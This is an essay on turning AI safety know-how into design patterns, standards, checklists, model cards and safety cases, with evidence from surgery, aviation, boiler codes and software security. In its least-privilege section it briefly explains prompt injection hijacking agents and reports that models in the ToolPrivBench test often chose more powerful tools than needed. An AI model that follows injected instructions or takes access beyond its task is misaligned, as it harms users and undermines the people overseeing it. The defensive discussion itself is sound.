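# Codifying AI safety practice as design patterns, standards and checklists

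## What does it mean to codify safety practice, and in what formats is it done?

AI safety practice is the set of methods that engineers, researchers and evaluators use to keep AI systems from causing harm, including how they test a model before release, what access they give it, and when they halt a deployment. They follow much of it by habit. Codifying it means writing down what they know so that others can apply it without having learned it from them. Companies, standards bodies, governments and volunteer security groups all do this, using a few recognised formats. Design patterns, engineering standards, checklists, taxonomies and safety cases came from older fields, while model cards and frontier safety frameworks originated in AI. People may leave a written rule unread, or formally approve it without changing how they work, so a document's existence is little evidence of its effect.

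### What writing can carry

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of why codification is hard. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that people know some things they cannot tell. He could ride a bicycle and swim, but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Such know-how is called tacit knowledge.

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that the device was small and fairly cheap, and that someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. But he recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a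 working one. Collins concluded that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on tacit rules. Even a pupil solving an equation relies on knowing, without being told, that "x" means the same in chalk as in ink.

Economists have asked which knowledge is worth writing down. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) criticizes economists for using "tacit" too loosely. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, the paper sets aside knowledge that nobody could ever put into words and focuses on the large body of knowledge that people could articulate but have not. Whether anyone writes that knowledge down then depends on the costs and benefits.

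Most of the effort in codifying a practice comes at the start, since copying the finished text takes almost none. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide the work into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it, and writing the messages. A cook who writes out a recipe only has to do the writing, because the language of cooking already exists. In a new field somebody has to do all three, and Kimble notes that the work increases when practitioners disagree.

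A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let F be the one-off cost of writing a piece of guidance, u the yearly cost of keeping it up to date, n the number of people who use it, b what each of them gains from it in a year, and T the number of years it stays valid. Writing it down pays when

T × (n × b − u) > F.

Suppose the guidance takes 400 hours to write and 50 hours a year to maintain, and saves each user two hours a year. The time saved matches the time spent after about two years and eight months with 100 users, or in under three months with 1,000. If the subject changes so much within a year that the text becomes useless, the group of 100 would have done better to keep sharing advice in conversation.

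A stable vocabulary is therefore important. Cowan (2001), in *Expert Systems*, notes that writers and readers must agree on what the symbols mean, and that building a community able to read them is itself an investment. Cowan, David and Foray called the shared reference a codebook, a kind of authorised dictionary. Readers who lack the codebook may not understand a sentence that is plain to those who have it. Kimble adds that upkeep is most difficult in a new activity whose codebook has not yet settled. AI safety is one such activity.

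Writing knowledge down also changes it. Cowan describes a firm processing gold, silver and platinum that, around 1992, began turning its production planners' know-how into several thousand "if … then" rules for a computer. The program produced plans much like the planners' own, but it reached them by different reasoning. David and Foray (2001), in *Economic Fundamentals of the Knowledge Society*, borrow the example of a written recipe, which can partly replace an absent grandmother. A manual greatly helps a trained technician working on a standard machine, but pilots and surgeons still need practice and simulation.

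Kimble takes the objection further, noting that early knowledge-management projects at the copier company Xerox recorded how the company thought the work was done and missed what staff had learned on the job, which later proved vital. And if Polanyi was right that every explicit instruction can only be understood with tacit knowledge, no one can cleanly separate what to write down from what to leave unwritten. This seems a good reason to doubt that documents can replace experienced people, but it is a much weaker reason not to write them, because most readers of safety guidance have some experience of their own.

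### The formats

A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring problem, described along with its context and drawbacks. Writers sometimes link patterns so that one leads to the next, and call the result a pattern language.

An engineering standard is a document agreed by a recognised body, containing requirements that a product, process or organisation can be checked against. ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to AI, is a management-system standard. This type of standard covers how an organisation runs its processes but largely leaves open how safe the product must be.

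A checklist is a short list of items to do or confirm at a set moment, such as just before a release. Its users should already know how to do each item, because the list does not explain how.

A model card is a short document, published with a model, that states the model's intended use, test results and limits. For major models, developers issue a longer report called a system card, which covers safety tests and safeguards.

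A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most advanced models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Its main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model must have the safeguards stated in the policy.

In AI safety, a taxonomy is an ordered set of named categories of hazards, weaknesses, attacks or failures. It helps people use the same name for the same problem, so that they can compare or count cases.

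A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone with the power to refuse that use should read the argument.

### Rules about designs, results and processes

Rules in the same format can act on different stages of a firm's work, and *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by stage. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules set a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules require the firm to plan by finding its own hazards, choosing its own controls and checking that they work.

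Coglianese and Lazer's clearest example is meat inspection. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which misses microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it could control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits and correct any breach. Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules work best where firms differ widely and regulators can hardly measure the outcome they want. Both conditions largely hold in AI development. The drawback is that such rules are vague about what counts as good management.

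For AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools), a design rule might require every agent to run without network access. A result rule might require that no agent complete an action outside its task during a set test. A process rule might require the company to keep and review a procedure for granting permissions, though a company can follow that procedure fully and still grant too much access.

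These types of rule can be hard to separate in practice. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, cites a 1988 court opinion that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark is hardly different from a rule that cars must have lights. Disclosure rules are also hard to classify. Coglianese and Lazer treat them as an elementary form of management-based rule when the purpose is to make managers notice what their firm is doing, but regard disclosure as a goal in its own right when the purpose is only to inform the public. Model cards can serve either purpose.

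### One lesson in seven formats

Security engineers have long held to the principle of least privilege, which says that a program or person should have no more access than the job needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of applying this principle task by task back to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Least privilege matters more for AI agents because of prompt injection, an attack in which an agent reads text containing instructions and follows them. The hijacked agent can then do anything its permissions allow.

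The least-privilege slogan leaves out much of the know-how needed to apply it. The access an agent needs changes with the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one code repository, where programmers store a project. The agent needs two read-only tools for this, but the user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires permission to write code, and the one after may involve another repository. An experienced engineer also expects agents to overreach. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a test, ToolPrivBench, in which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and did so more often after a temporary failure. Access also has several layers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists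 which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what exactly the agent passes to it, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

A design pattern has room for a good part of this. An entry might read:

> *Task-Scoped Permissions.* Context: An agent uses tools on tasks that vary. Problem: Broad standing access makes the tasks easy but also makes any hijacking of the agent serious. Solution: The system gives each task its own tools and credentials, withdraws them afterwards, and asks a person before widening them. Drawbacks: The system wrongly refuses some actions, interrupts users, and adds delay.

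The pattern preserves both the reason for the practice and its drawbacks. A fuller entry could also explain why the solution suits AI agents in particular. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* explains that companies settled for granting access by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as text from which software can work out the permissions. The pattern isn't binding, so engineers are free to ignore it.

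A standard supplies the force:

> The organisation shall grant each AI agent only the permissions its current task requires, record each grant, and review the records at planned intervals.

An auditor can check for the records, but deciding what a task "requires" takes judgement that the sentence doesn't supply. Government guidance already uses similar wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international expert report, quotes Singapore's advice to "apply the principle of least privilege to limit tools available to each agent". It finds comparable advice in China and the United States, none of it yet enforceable as regulation.

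On a checklist the lesson shrinks to a few questions at a particular moment:

> Before the agent starts: Unneeded tools removed? Credentials read-only and for this repository alone? Expiry time set? Approver for any extra access named?

This catches the step that a competent person skips when busy. Huawei Cloud, for example, warns users of the OpenClaw agent "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time", in advice that the *Singapore Consensus* cites. But without the explanation, the read-only question is wrong for the build-fixing task, and a novice would not know that.

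In a model card the lesson becomes a statement of fact:

> This system is intended for coding inside an isolated workspace with network access off. It has been tested with tools that read files and edit the workspace, but not with administrator credentials.

According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes agents that run in isolated environments, with network access off by default and edits confined to the active workspace. A careful reader can infer what to do from this, but nothing obliges anyone to do it, and the people who deploy an agent often have more control over its permissions than its developer does.

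The frontier safety framework suits this lesson least:

> Once a model reaches our threshold for autonomous cyberattack, no agent that runs on it inside the company may hold standing credentials. The head of safety must approve exceptions.

The rule now includes a trigger, a commitment and a responsible person. But it doesn't cover any model below the threshold, and an agent running on such a model can delete a customer's files if it has too much access.

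A taxonomy keeps the failure and drops the remedy:

> Excess privilege: an agent holds or gains access beyond what its task requires. See also: stolen credentials, tool misuse.

The security community's taxonomy is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025). It classifies cases in which leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope as "Identity & Privilege Abuse" (ASI03). Some taxonomies also include part of the remedy. The *Singapore Consensus*, for example, lists a principle and example practices beside each hazard.

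A safety case turns the advice into a claim about one system:

> The claim is that a hijacked issue-summarising agent cannot alter code. The argument is that the agent holds no credential that permits writing. The evidence is the credential settings and the results of attack tests. The assumption is that the permission software interpreted the task correctly.

This format is meant to open the reasoning to challenge. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* supports the argument, because nobody can misuse a credential that does not exist, however capable the agent is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* undermines the assumption, since a task description can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for broader access than the user intended. The drawback of the format is that each argument applies only to a particular agent and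 its tools, so another agent, or the same agent with a new tool, needs a new argument.

| Format | Who reads it | What it demands | How users show compliance | Who revises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design pattern | Engineers designing a system | Nothing; it offers a solution | No formal test; colleagues review the design | Its authors and other practitioners |
| Engineering standard | Compliance staff, auditors, buyers | Stated requirements | Audit, test or certificate | The standards body |
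| Checklist | The person doing the task | Every item, at a set moment | Completed items, sometimes a signature | The team or institution using it |
| Model card | People choosing, deploying or studying a model | Disclosure by the developer | Publication | The developer |
| Frontier safety framework | The developer's staff, governments, the public | Tests, and safeguards at thresholds | The developer's reports, sometimes outside review | The developer |
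| Taxonomy | Security analysts, people reporting incidents | Consistent naming | No formal test; the terms appear in reports | The organisation maintaining it |
| Safety case | Whoever approves the system | A convincing argument for one use | A reviewer accepts the argument | The developer or operator, when the system changes |

### Four levels of effect

People who claim that a format "shapes practice" may mean any of four things. The weakest is awareness, which means that the intended readers know the document exists and roughly what it contains. Adoption is a formal step, such as a company publishing a card, obtaining a certificate or writing a rule into its policy. Changed behaviour means that people work differently than they would without the format. The last is fewer failures, which means that the format reduces accidents, breaches or injuries.

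For the permissions lesson, awareness means a developer recognises the code ASI03, and adoption means a company policy mentions least privilege. Behaviour has changed if a smaller share of agents run with write access they never use. Failures have fallen if hijacked agents do less damage than they would have under the old permissions.

Awareness and publication are the easiest to measure, using surveys and counts of published documents. Behaviour is harder because measuring it requires logs or direct observation, preferably with a comparison group. Failures are the hardest because serious ones may be rare, organisations may not report them, and the agents themselves change during the study.

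Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A company can adopt a policy that its engineers bypass. Tighter permissions may change behaviour for a month but block so many legitimate actions that users switch them off, and the failures return. A later level can also be reached without an earlier one. If a coding tool ships with network access turned off, its users behave more safely even if they have never heard of least privilege.

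## When have checklists and engineering codes made medicine, aviation and industry safer?

Medicine has the best evidence on whether a written format reduces failures, because hospitals count deaths and infections, and some have compared results with and without a checklist. The findings conflict, for reasons that are useful to anyone writing safety guidance. Aviation and boiler engineering have used checklists and codes for longer but have tested them less rigorously.

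### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, and a team led from Harvard condensed them into a checklist of 19 items. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points. Before anaesthesia, staff confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

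Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced, over a week to a month, with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

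The share of patients who received all six safety steps that the researchers tracked also rose, from 34% to 57%. But the figures for single hospitals suggest that these steps explain only part of the fall in complications. One hospital in a rich country completed all six for 94% of its patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. A hospital in a poorer country cut its rate from 21.4% to 5.5% without completing all six for any patient, though the share of its patients who were given antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%. Haynes and colleagues thought that several changes had probably worked together, including pausing for introductions and briefings, and giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

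The study had no control group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved in those months. Staff may also work more carefully when they know that someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer did not explain the fall in complications. This does not rule out the Hawthorne effect, because staff without an observer still knew that their hospital had started a safety project.

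A much larger test followed in Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. These changes were small even though hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

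### Why the surgical results differ

The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the list and co-wrote the eight-hospital study, responded to the Ontario paper in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He argued that the Ontario study was too small to detect the benefit, since many of the procedures, such as eye operations, almost never kill anyone. The statistics partly support his argument. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. But the interval excludes anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, at least for Ontario in those months.

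Gawande's other argument was that many Ontario teams were probably not using the list. He notes that almost all British hospitals reported adopting it after a national order, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases. Later research supports his distrust of such reports. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The quality of completion was 89% according to the records but 47% according to the video. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) studied 212 blood-vessel procedures at one centre. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) notes that reported adherence was also better than observed adherence in this Belgian study.

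Poor use of a checklist can hide a real effect. Suppose proper use cuts deaths by 40%, but only one team in five uses the checklist properly. Deaths across all the teams then fall by 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, which is about what Ontario recorded. But a checklist that cut deaths by 8% for every team would produce the same total. Researchers could tell these cases apart only by observing the teams, and Urbach and colleagues had only the hospitals' own reports.

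Comparing teams by how fully they used the list has a different problem. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that completed the list for only 39% of operations after making it compulsory. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients with a complete list but did not fall for the others. Urbach and colleagues suspect much of the difference comes from which patients got a complete list. A team rushing to save a bleeding patient is more likely to skip items, and that patient is more likely to die with or without the list.

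A randomised trial avoids some of this. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that introduced the list to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. The researchers could compare each specialty before and after it received the list, and also with specialties still waiting for it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% across all operations after the list was introduced, and to 11.5% in those where staff completed it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance.

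This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after study, though five specialties is a small number to randomise. The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33% of the sample before the list to 55% after it. The effect on complications remained after statistical adjustment for this change, but the adjusted analysis left out the 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the list.

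Programmes that trained teams or worked closely with hospitals have mostly done better than Ontario's order. Gawande cites a programme that gave surgical teams in 74 American veterans' hospitals a day of training and reduced deaths by 18% compared with controls. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme. According to *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in 44 other hospitals went from 3.50% to 3.71%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. But hospitals that volunteer for a programme and complete it may have more motivated managers, who also make other improvements.

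Scotland introduced its checklist programme over several years, with local champions in every hospital and continuing checks on use. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay et al., 2019) reports that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014, with most of the fall coming around the time the checklist was introduced. Patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation, but surgery may have become safer in other ways.

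Many people credit teamwork for these gains. The list makes people who may never have met say their names and discuss what could go wrong, and a nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to object later. The evidence for a deeper change in culture is weaker. In a parallel study, Haugen and colleagues did not find the improvement in safety culture they had expected, although teams reported coping better with complex situations. Training does not guarantee gains either. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 ran some kind of educational programme or special intervention, though the province did not require formal team training.

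Hospitals also differ in how much room they have to improve. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found that complications fell in poorer settings but apparently not in developed countries. This is according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety. The Norwegian trial is an exception. Together, the studies give fair support to the claim that the checklist reduces complications when teams use all of it. They give weaker support to the claim that it reduces deaths, and little to the claim that a government can get either result by ordering hospitals to adopt it.

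### Bloodstream infections in intensive care

Intensive-care staff often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues chose five precautions already supported by good evidence: washing hands, covering the patient with full sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing the catheter once the patient no longer needs it.

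*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports results from 103 intensive-care units. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The study had no control group, but the improvement was large and lasted through the follow-up.

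The programme involved much more than the simple checklist that news reports often credited. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit. Hospitals put the supplies on one cart so that staff didn't have to search for items such as drapes. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and the units regularly received their own infection figures.

In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) examined why the programme worked. They argue that hospitals joined partly because others were joining, and that the units formed a community whose members did not want to let one another down. Staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve, though many had thought of them as an unavoidable consequence of intensive care. Each unit could see from its infection figures how it was doing, and the leaders put pressure on units that fell behind. This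 explanation was developed after the fact by a team that included the programme's leader, Pronovost, and nobody has tested its parts separately.

England tried to repeat the result with a national programme, Matching Michigan. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) found that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the Michigan figure. But units that joined later had improved before they started. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections, which English hospitals had been trying to reduce for years. Anyone comparing only the rates before and after the programme would have attributed the whole fall to it.

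For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent time in English units and found that the programme had transformed very few of them. Many staff saw it as one more demand from above, or believed that they already followed the precautions. The researchers had also found, in *What Counts?* (2012), that units collected and classified infection data differently, so staff had reason to doubt comparisons between them. The Michigan programme's documents were easier to bring to England than its community and trusted data.

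Michigan's own hospitals had similar difficulty when they extended the approach from catheters to surgery. *Surgical checklists may not be effective at improving safety, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes Keystone Surgery, a programme modelled on the intensive-care work. *Checklists may not help improve surgical outcomes, study finds* (Becker's ASC Review) reports that researchers examined records of 64,891 patients and found no improvement in wound infections, complications or deaths at the 14 participating hospitals. Catheter infections have a few known causes that five precautions address, whereas deaths after surgery have many causes, a good share of them outside the operating room.

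### Cockpit checklists

Checklists became established among pilots after 1935, when a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in Ohio because the crew had left its control surfaces locked. The pilots knew about the lock but forgot to release it, so more training in how it worked would have helped little.

Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener's study *Cockpit Checklists* (1993) distinguishes two ways airline crews use checklists. In read and do, one pilot reads an item and the crew then carries it out. In do and confirm, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory, usually moving across the panels in a fixed order, and then reads the list to verify the result. Read and do suits rare emergencies, whose steps crews can't be expected to remember, but if the crew skips a line, there is no second pass to catch the missed step. Do and confirm suits routine work and provides that second pass, but only if the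 crew actually checks the aircraft again while reading the list.

Flight crews often don't carry out checklists properly. Degani and Wiener describe pilots who recite several items in one breath, answer from memory, or see the setting they expect to see. An interruption from air traffic control can make a crew lose its place and resume too far down the list. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply with the actual setting, such as the flap angle, because "set" or "checked" is easy to say without looking. They also advise putting the most important items first, before an interruption is likely, and ending with a call that the list is complete.

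Two American crashes show the main ways a checklist can fail. In Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew skipped the taxi checklist and tried to take off without extending the flaps, which a wing needs for lift at low speed. The system that should have warned them had no electrical power, and 156 people died. In Dallas a year later, a Delta crew read the checklist. One pilot called out the flaps and another gave the correct reply, but the flaps were still up. The plane crashed on takeoff, and 14 people died.

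Such investigations can show how a checklist fails but not how many accidents it prevents, and airlines have no comparable group of crews flying without one. Simulators can partly fill this gap. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested aviation's read-and-do method in simulated operating-room emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the lists and 23% without them. Each team faced some crises with the lists and some without, so differences between teams don't account for the result, though the trial involved no real patients.

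### The American boiler code

Steam boilers powered nineteenth-century factories and ships, and they sometimes exploded. Congress first responded by regulating steamboats, as the historian John Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). An 1838 law required inspections but gave inspectors no technical criteria for passing or failing a boiler, and it achieved little. An 1852 law set pressure limits, required tests, and created a federal inspection service. Burke judges it much more effective than the 1838 law.

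The federal government left factory boilers largely unregulated, but insurers inspected some of them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it insured. The company had to pay when one exploded, so it had a direct interest in finding corrosion before that happened, and it could refuse to insure owners who would not make repairs.

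In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state passed a boiler law in 1907 and set up a board representing boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers to write the rules. Other states began writing their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to draft a uniform code, and issued the first edition in 1915.

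The code turned engineering judgement into calculations that an inspector could repeat. For a cylindrical boiler shell, the highest permitted pressure was

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F),

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's, R the inside radius, and F a safety factor of at least 5. Take steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, in a plate half an inch thick, with a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches. The limit is then about 147 pounds per square inch, a fifth of the pressure at which the seam should fail. The margin allows for flaws and wear that the formula omits. A formula like this suits equipment built to a common form, while operators of more individual plants, such as offshore oil platforms, often have to argue for their safety in a safety case.

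ASME could not enforce the code itself. The code took effect because states and cities wrote it into law and insurers wanted boilers that met it. An independent inspector examined each boiler during construction, and the manufacturer stamped it to show that it complied. In 1919 state and city inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which registered boilers and set common qualifications for inspectors so that officials in one state could trust a stamp from another.

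Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, and the code very probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because other things changed too. Steelmaking improved, welding replaced rivets, and newer boiler designs released less energy when they failed. Factories also switched to electric motors, which removed many boilers from crowded workplaces. A raw count of explosions doesn't separate these causes. A fair estimate would need at least the number of boilers in use and a comparison between states that adopted the code early and late.

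### What the successful cases have in common

The more successful checklists and engineering codes cover tasks that change little. Clinicians insert a catheter into a vein in much the same way each time, and a pressure formula remains valid as long as the steel and the shape fit its assumptions. People can therefore spend years improving a checklist or engineering code before it goes out of date. Security checklists for code review are at a disadvantage because each change to a program can introduce a new kind of fault.

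People also use the document at a clear point, before the first cut, before take-off or before a boiler enters service, when they can still stop the work with little disruption. Teams are more likely to skip the surgical checklist's last stage, since the operation is over and people want to leave. In the operations that Møller and colleagues filmed, every team carried out the first two stages, but only 80% carried out the third.

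Feedback has to track the outcome people care about. Michigan's intensive care units regularly saw their infection rates. Ontario instead published how often hospitals reported using the surgical checklist, which rewarded them for reporting high use whether or not staff had paused to talk.

Finally, someone other than the person doing the work checks it and can stop it, as the Michigan nurses and the boiler inspectors could. The second pilot has this role in a cockpit, but the example of the Dallas crew shows that a check does little if the person answering does not look. No study has varied these four conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The English programme is a reason not to treat them as a recipe, because it gave units the same precautions and regular figures, but most of the improvement seems to have come from other causes.

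## Which formats changed practice in software security?

Software security engineers have used lists, checklists, patterns and standards for more than twenty years, and researchers have tested several of them. The best evidence of fewer failures is for safe coding, which builds security rules into languages, libraries or tools so that the unsafe choice is hard or impossible to make. Compliance standards clearly change what organisations do, but how many breaches they prevent is less clear. Most security professionals know lists such as the OWASP Top 10, yet the flaws on them remain common. In experiments, security checklists and written design patterns have shown little measurable benefit.

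### How experts compile the lists

OWASP publishes a Top 10 of security risks in web applications every few years, and now has similar lists for AI systems. The 2025 web edition begins with broken access control, which lets users see or do things they should not. Injection comes fifth. In SQL injection, the best-known kind, an attacker types a database command into a form and a badly written program runs it.

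For this edition, OWASP (2025) collected test results, many of them from security companies, on more than 2.8 million applications. It counted each weakness only once per application, because automated tools list every instance while human testers tend to report a weakness once. It then grouped the weaknesses into 12 categories and ranked the categories using these counts and scores for how easily attackers can exploit each weakness and how much damage follows. This ranking filled eight of the ten final places, and a survey of practitioners filled the other two.

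The survey compensates for slow data, since OWASP explains that years may pass between the discovery of a new kind of weakness and a reliable way to test for it at scale. Supply chain failures, in which the danger enters through other people's code or build tools, appeared least often in the data. But practitioners voted overwhelmingly to treat them as a top concern, and the category ranked third.

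The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a much longer taxonomy, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) traces it to a list of about 290 types of mistake, which researchers drew from more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 weaknesses. Before CWE, people used different names for the same mistake, which made it hard to compare security tools or pass lessons back to developers. A sister system, CVE, gives a number to each publicly reported flaw in a particular product, so that a company knows which flaw to patch. The CWE code names the kind of mistake behind that flaw.

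Each year MITRE also ranks the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the latest ranking used 39,080 vulnerability records and the formula

score = F × S × 100,

where F is how often the weakness caused a vulnerability and S is the average severity of those vulnerabilities. MITRE rescales both so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A weakness with F = 0.5 and S = 0.8 scores 40, while a rare but devastating one with F = 0.01 and S = 1 scores only 1. The ranking therefore favours common mistakes over rare disasters, which is what MITRE intends.

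A weakness can also fall in this ranking because MITRE has changed how it counts. Until 2025, MITRE converted detailed codes into a simplified set of 130. When it stopped, improper privilege management (CWE-269) dropped off the list. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) counts 219 records for it, but the old method would have given 633. The drop is therefore not evidence that developers had adopted least privilege.

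MITRE's other well-known taxonomy, ATT&CK, describes what attackers do after choosing a target. MITRE's analysts study reports of real intrusions and sort the attackers' actions into tactics (aims, such as stealing passwords) and techniques (ways of achieving them). Security teams use these categories to describe intrusions, plan practice attacks, and chart which techniques their monitoring should detect. A completed chart is evidence that a team has adopted ATT&CK, but the team still needs a realistic test to find out whether its monitoring would catch an attack.

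### Familiar lists and persistent flaws

People know about these lists and use them, and CWE has changed how organisations classify flaws. MITRE reports that the organisations publishing vulnerability records supplied a CWE code for 67% of them in the 2025 data, up from 53% a year earlier. Among codes in the Top 25, the share that MITRE discourages, mostly because they are too abstract to act on, fell from about 10% to 5%. So flaws are being classified more often and more precisely, though this doesn't mean developers are writing fewer of them.

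The web Top 10 has become less specific about what developers should fix. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by NVISO, a security firm that tests applications, notes that OWASP first presented it as a list of vulnerabilities needing immediate remediation. OWASP now describes it mainly as an awareness document, and half of its categories cover more than 30 CWE weaknesses each. Developers can use a category as broad as "insecure design" to begin discussing security, but it is hard to check code against.

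Some figures suggest that applications have nonetheless improved. IT Brew (2025) reported that Veracode, a company that sells security testing, found that 52% of applications passed its test for OWASP Top 10 flaws in 2025, up from 32% five years earlier. The pass rate fell to 50% in Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026).

Veracode's samples are very large. *2025 State of Software Security* (2025), from Veracode's research partner Cyentia, gives a sample of 1.3 million applications, and Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) gives 1.6 million. But these are applications whose owners arranged for testing, so they may not represent software in general. As a vendor, Veracode also has an interest in showing both that testing works and that customers need more of it. OWASP revised its list in 2021, so which flaws were counted may also have changed.

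Even if there was a real improvement, the list may not have caused it. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, credits better tools, more attention from company leaders, and new American and European rules. NVISO credits software frameworks, the ready-made code on which most developers now build. Frameworks handle database queries and web pages so safely by default that a developer almost has to try to introduce SQL injection or cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run hostile code in another visitor's browser.

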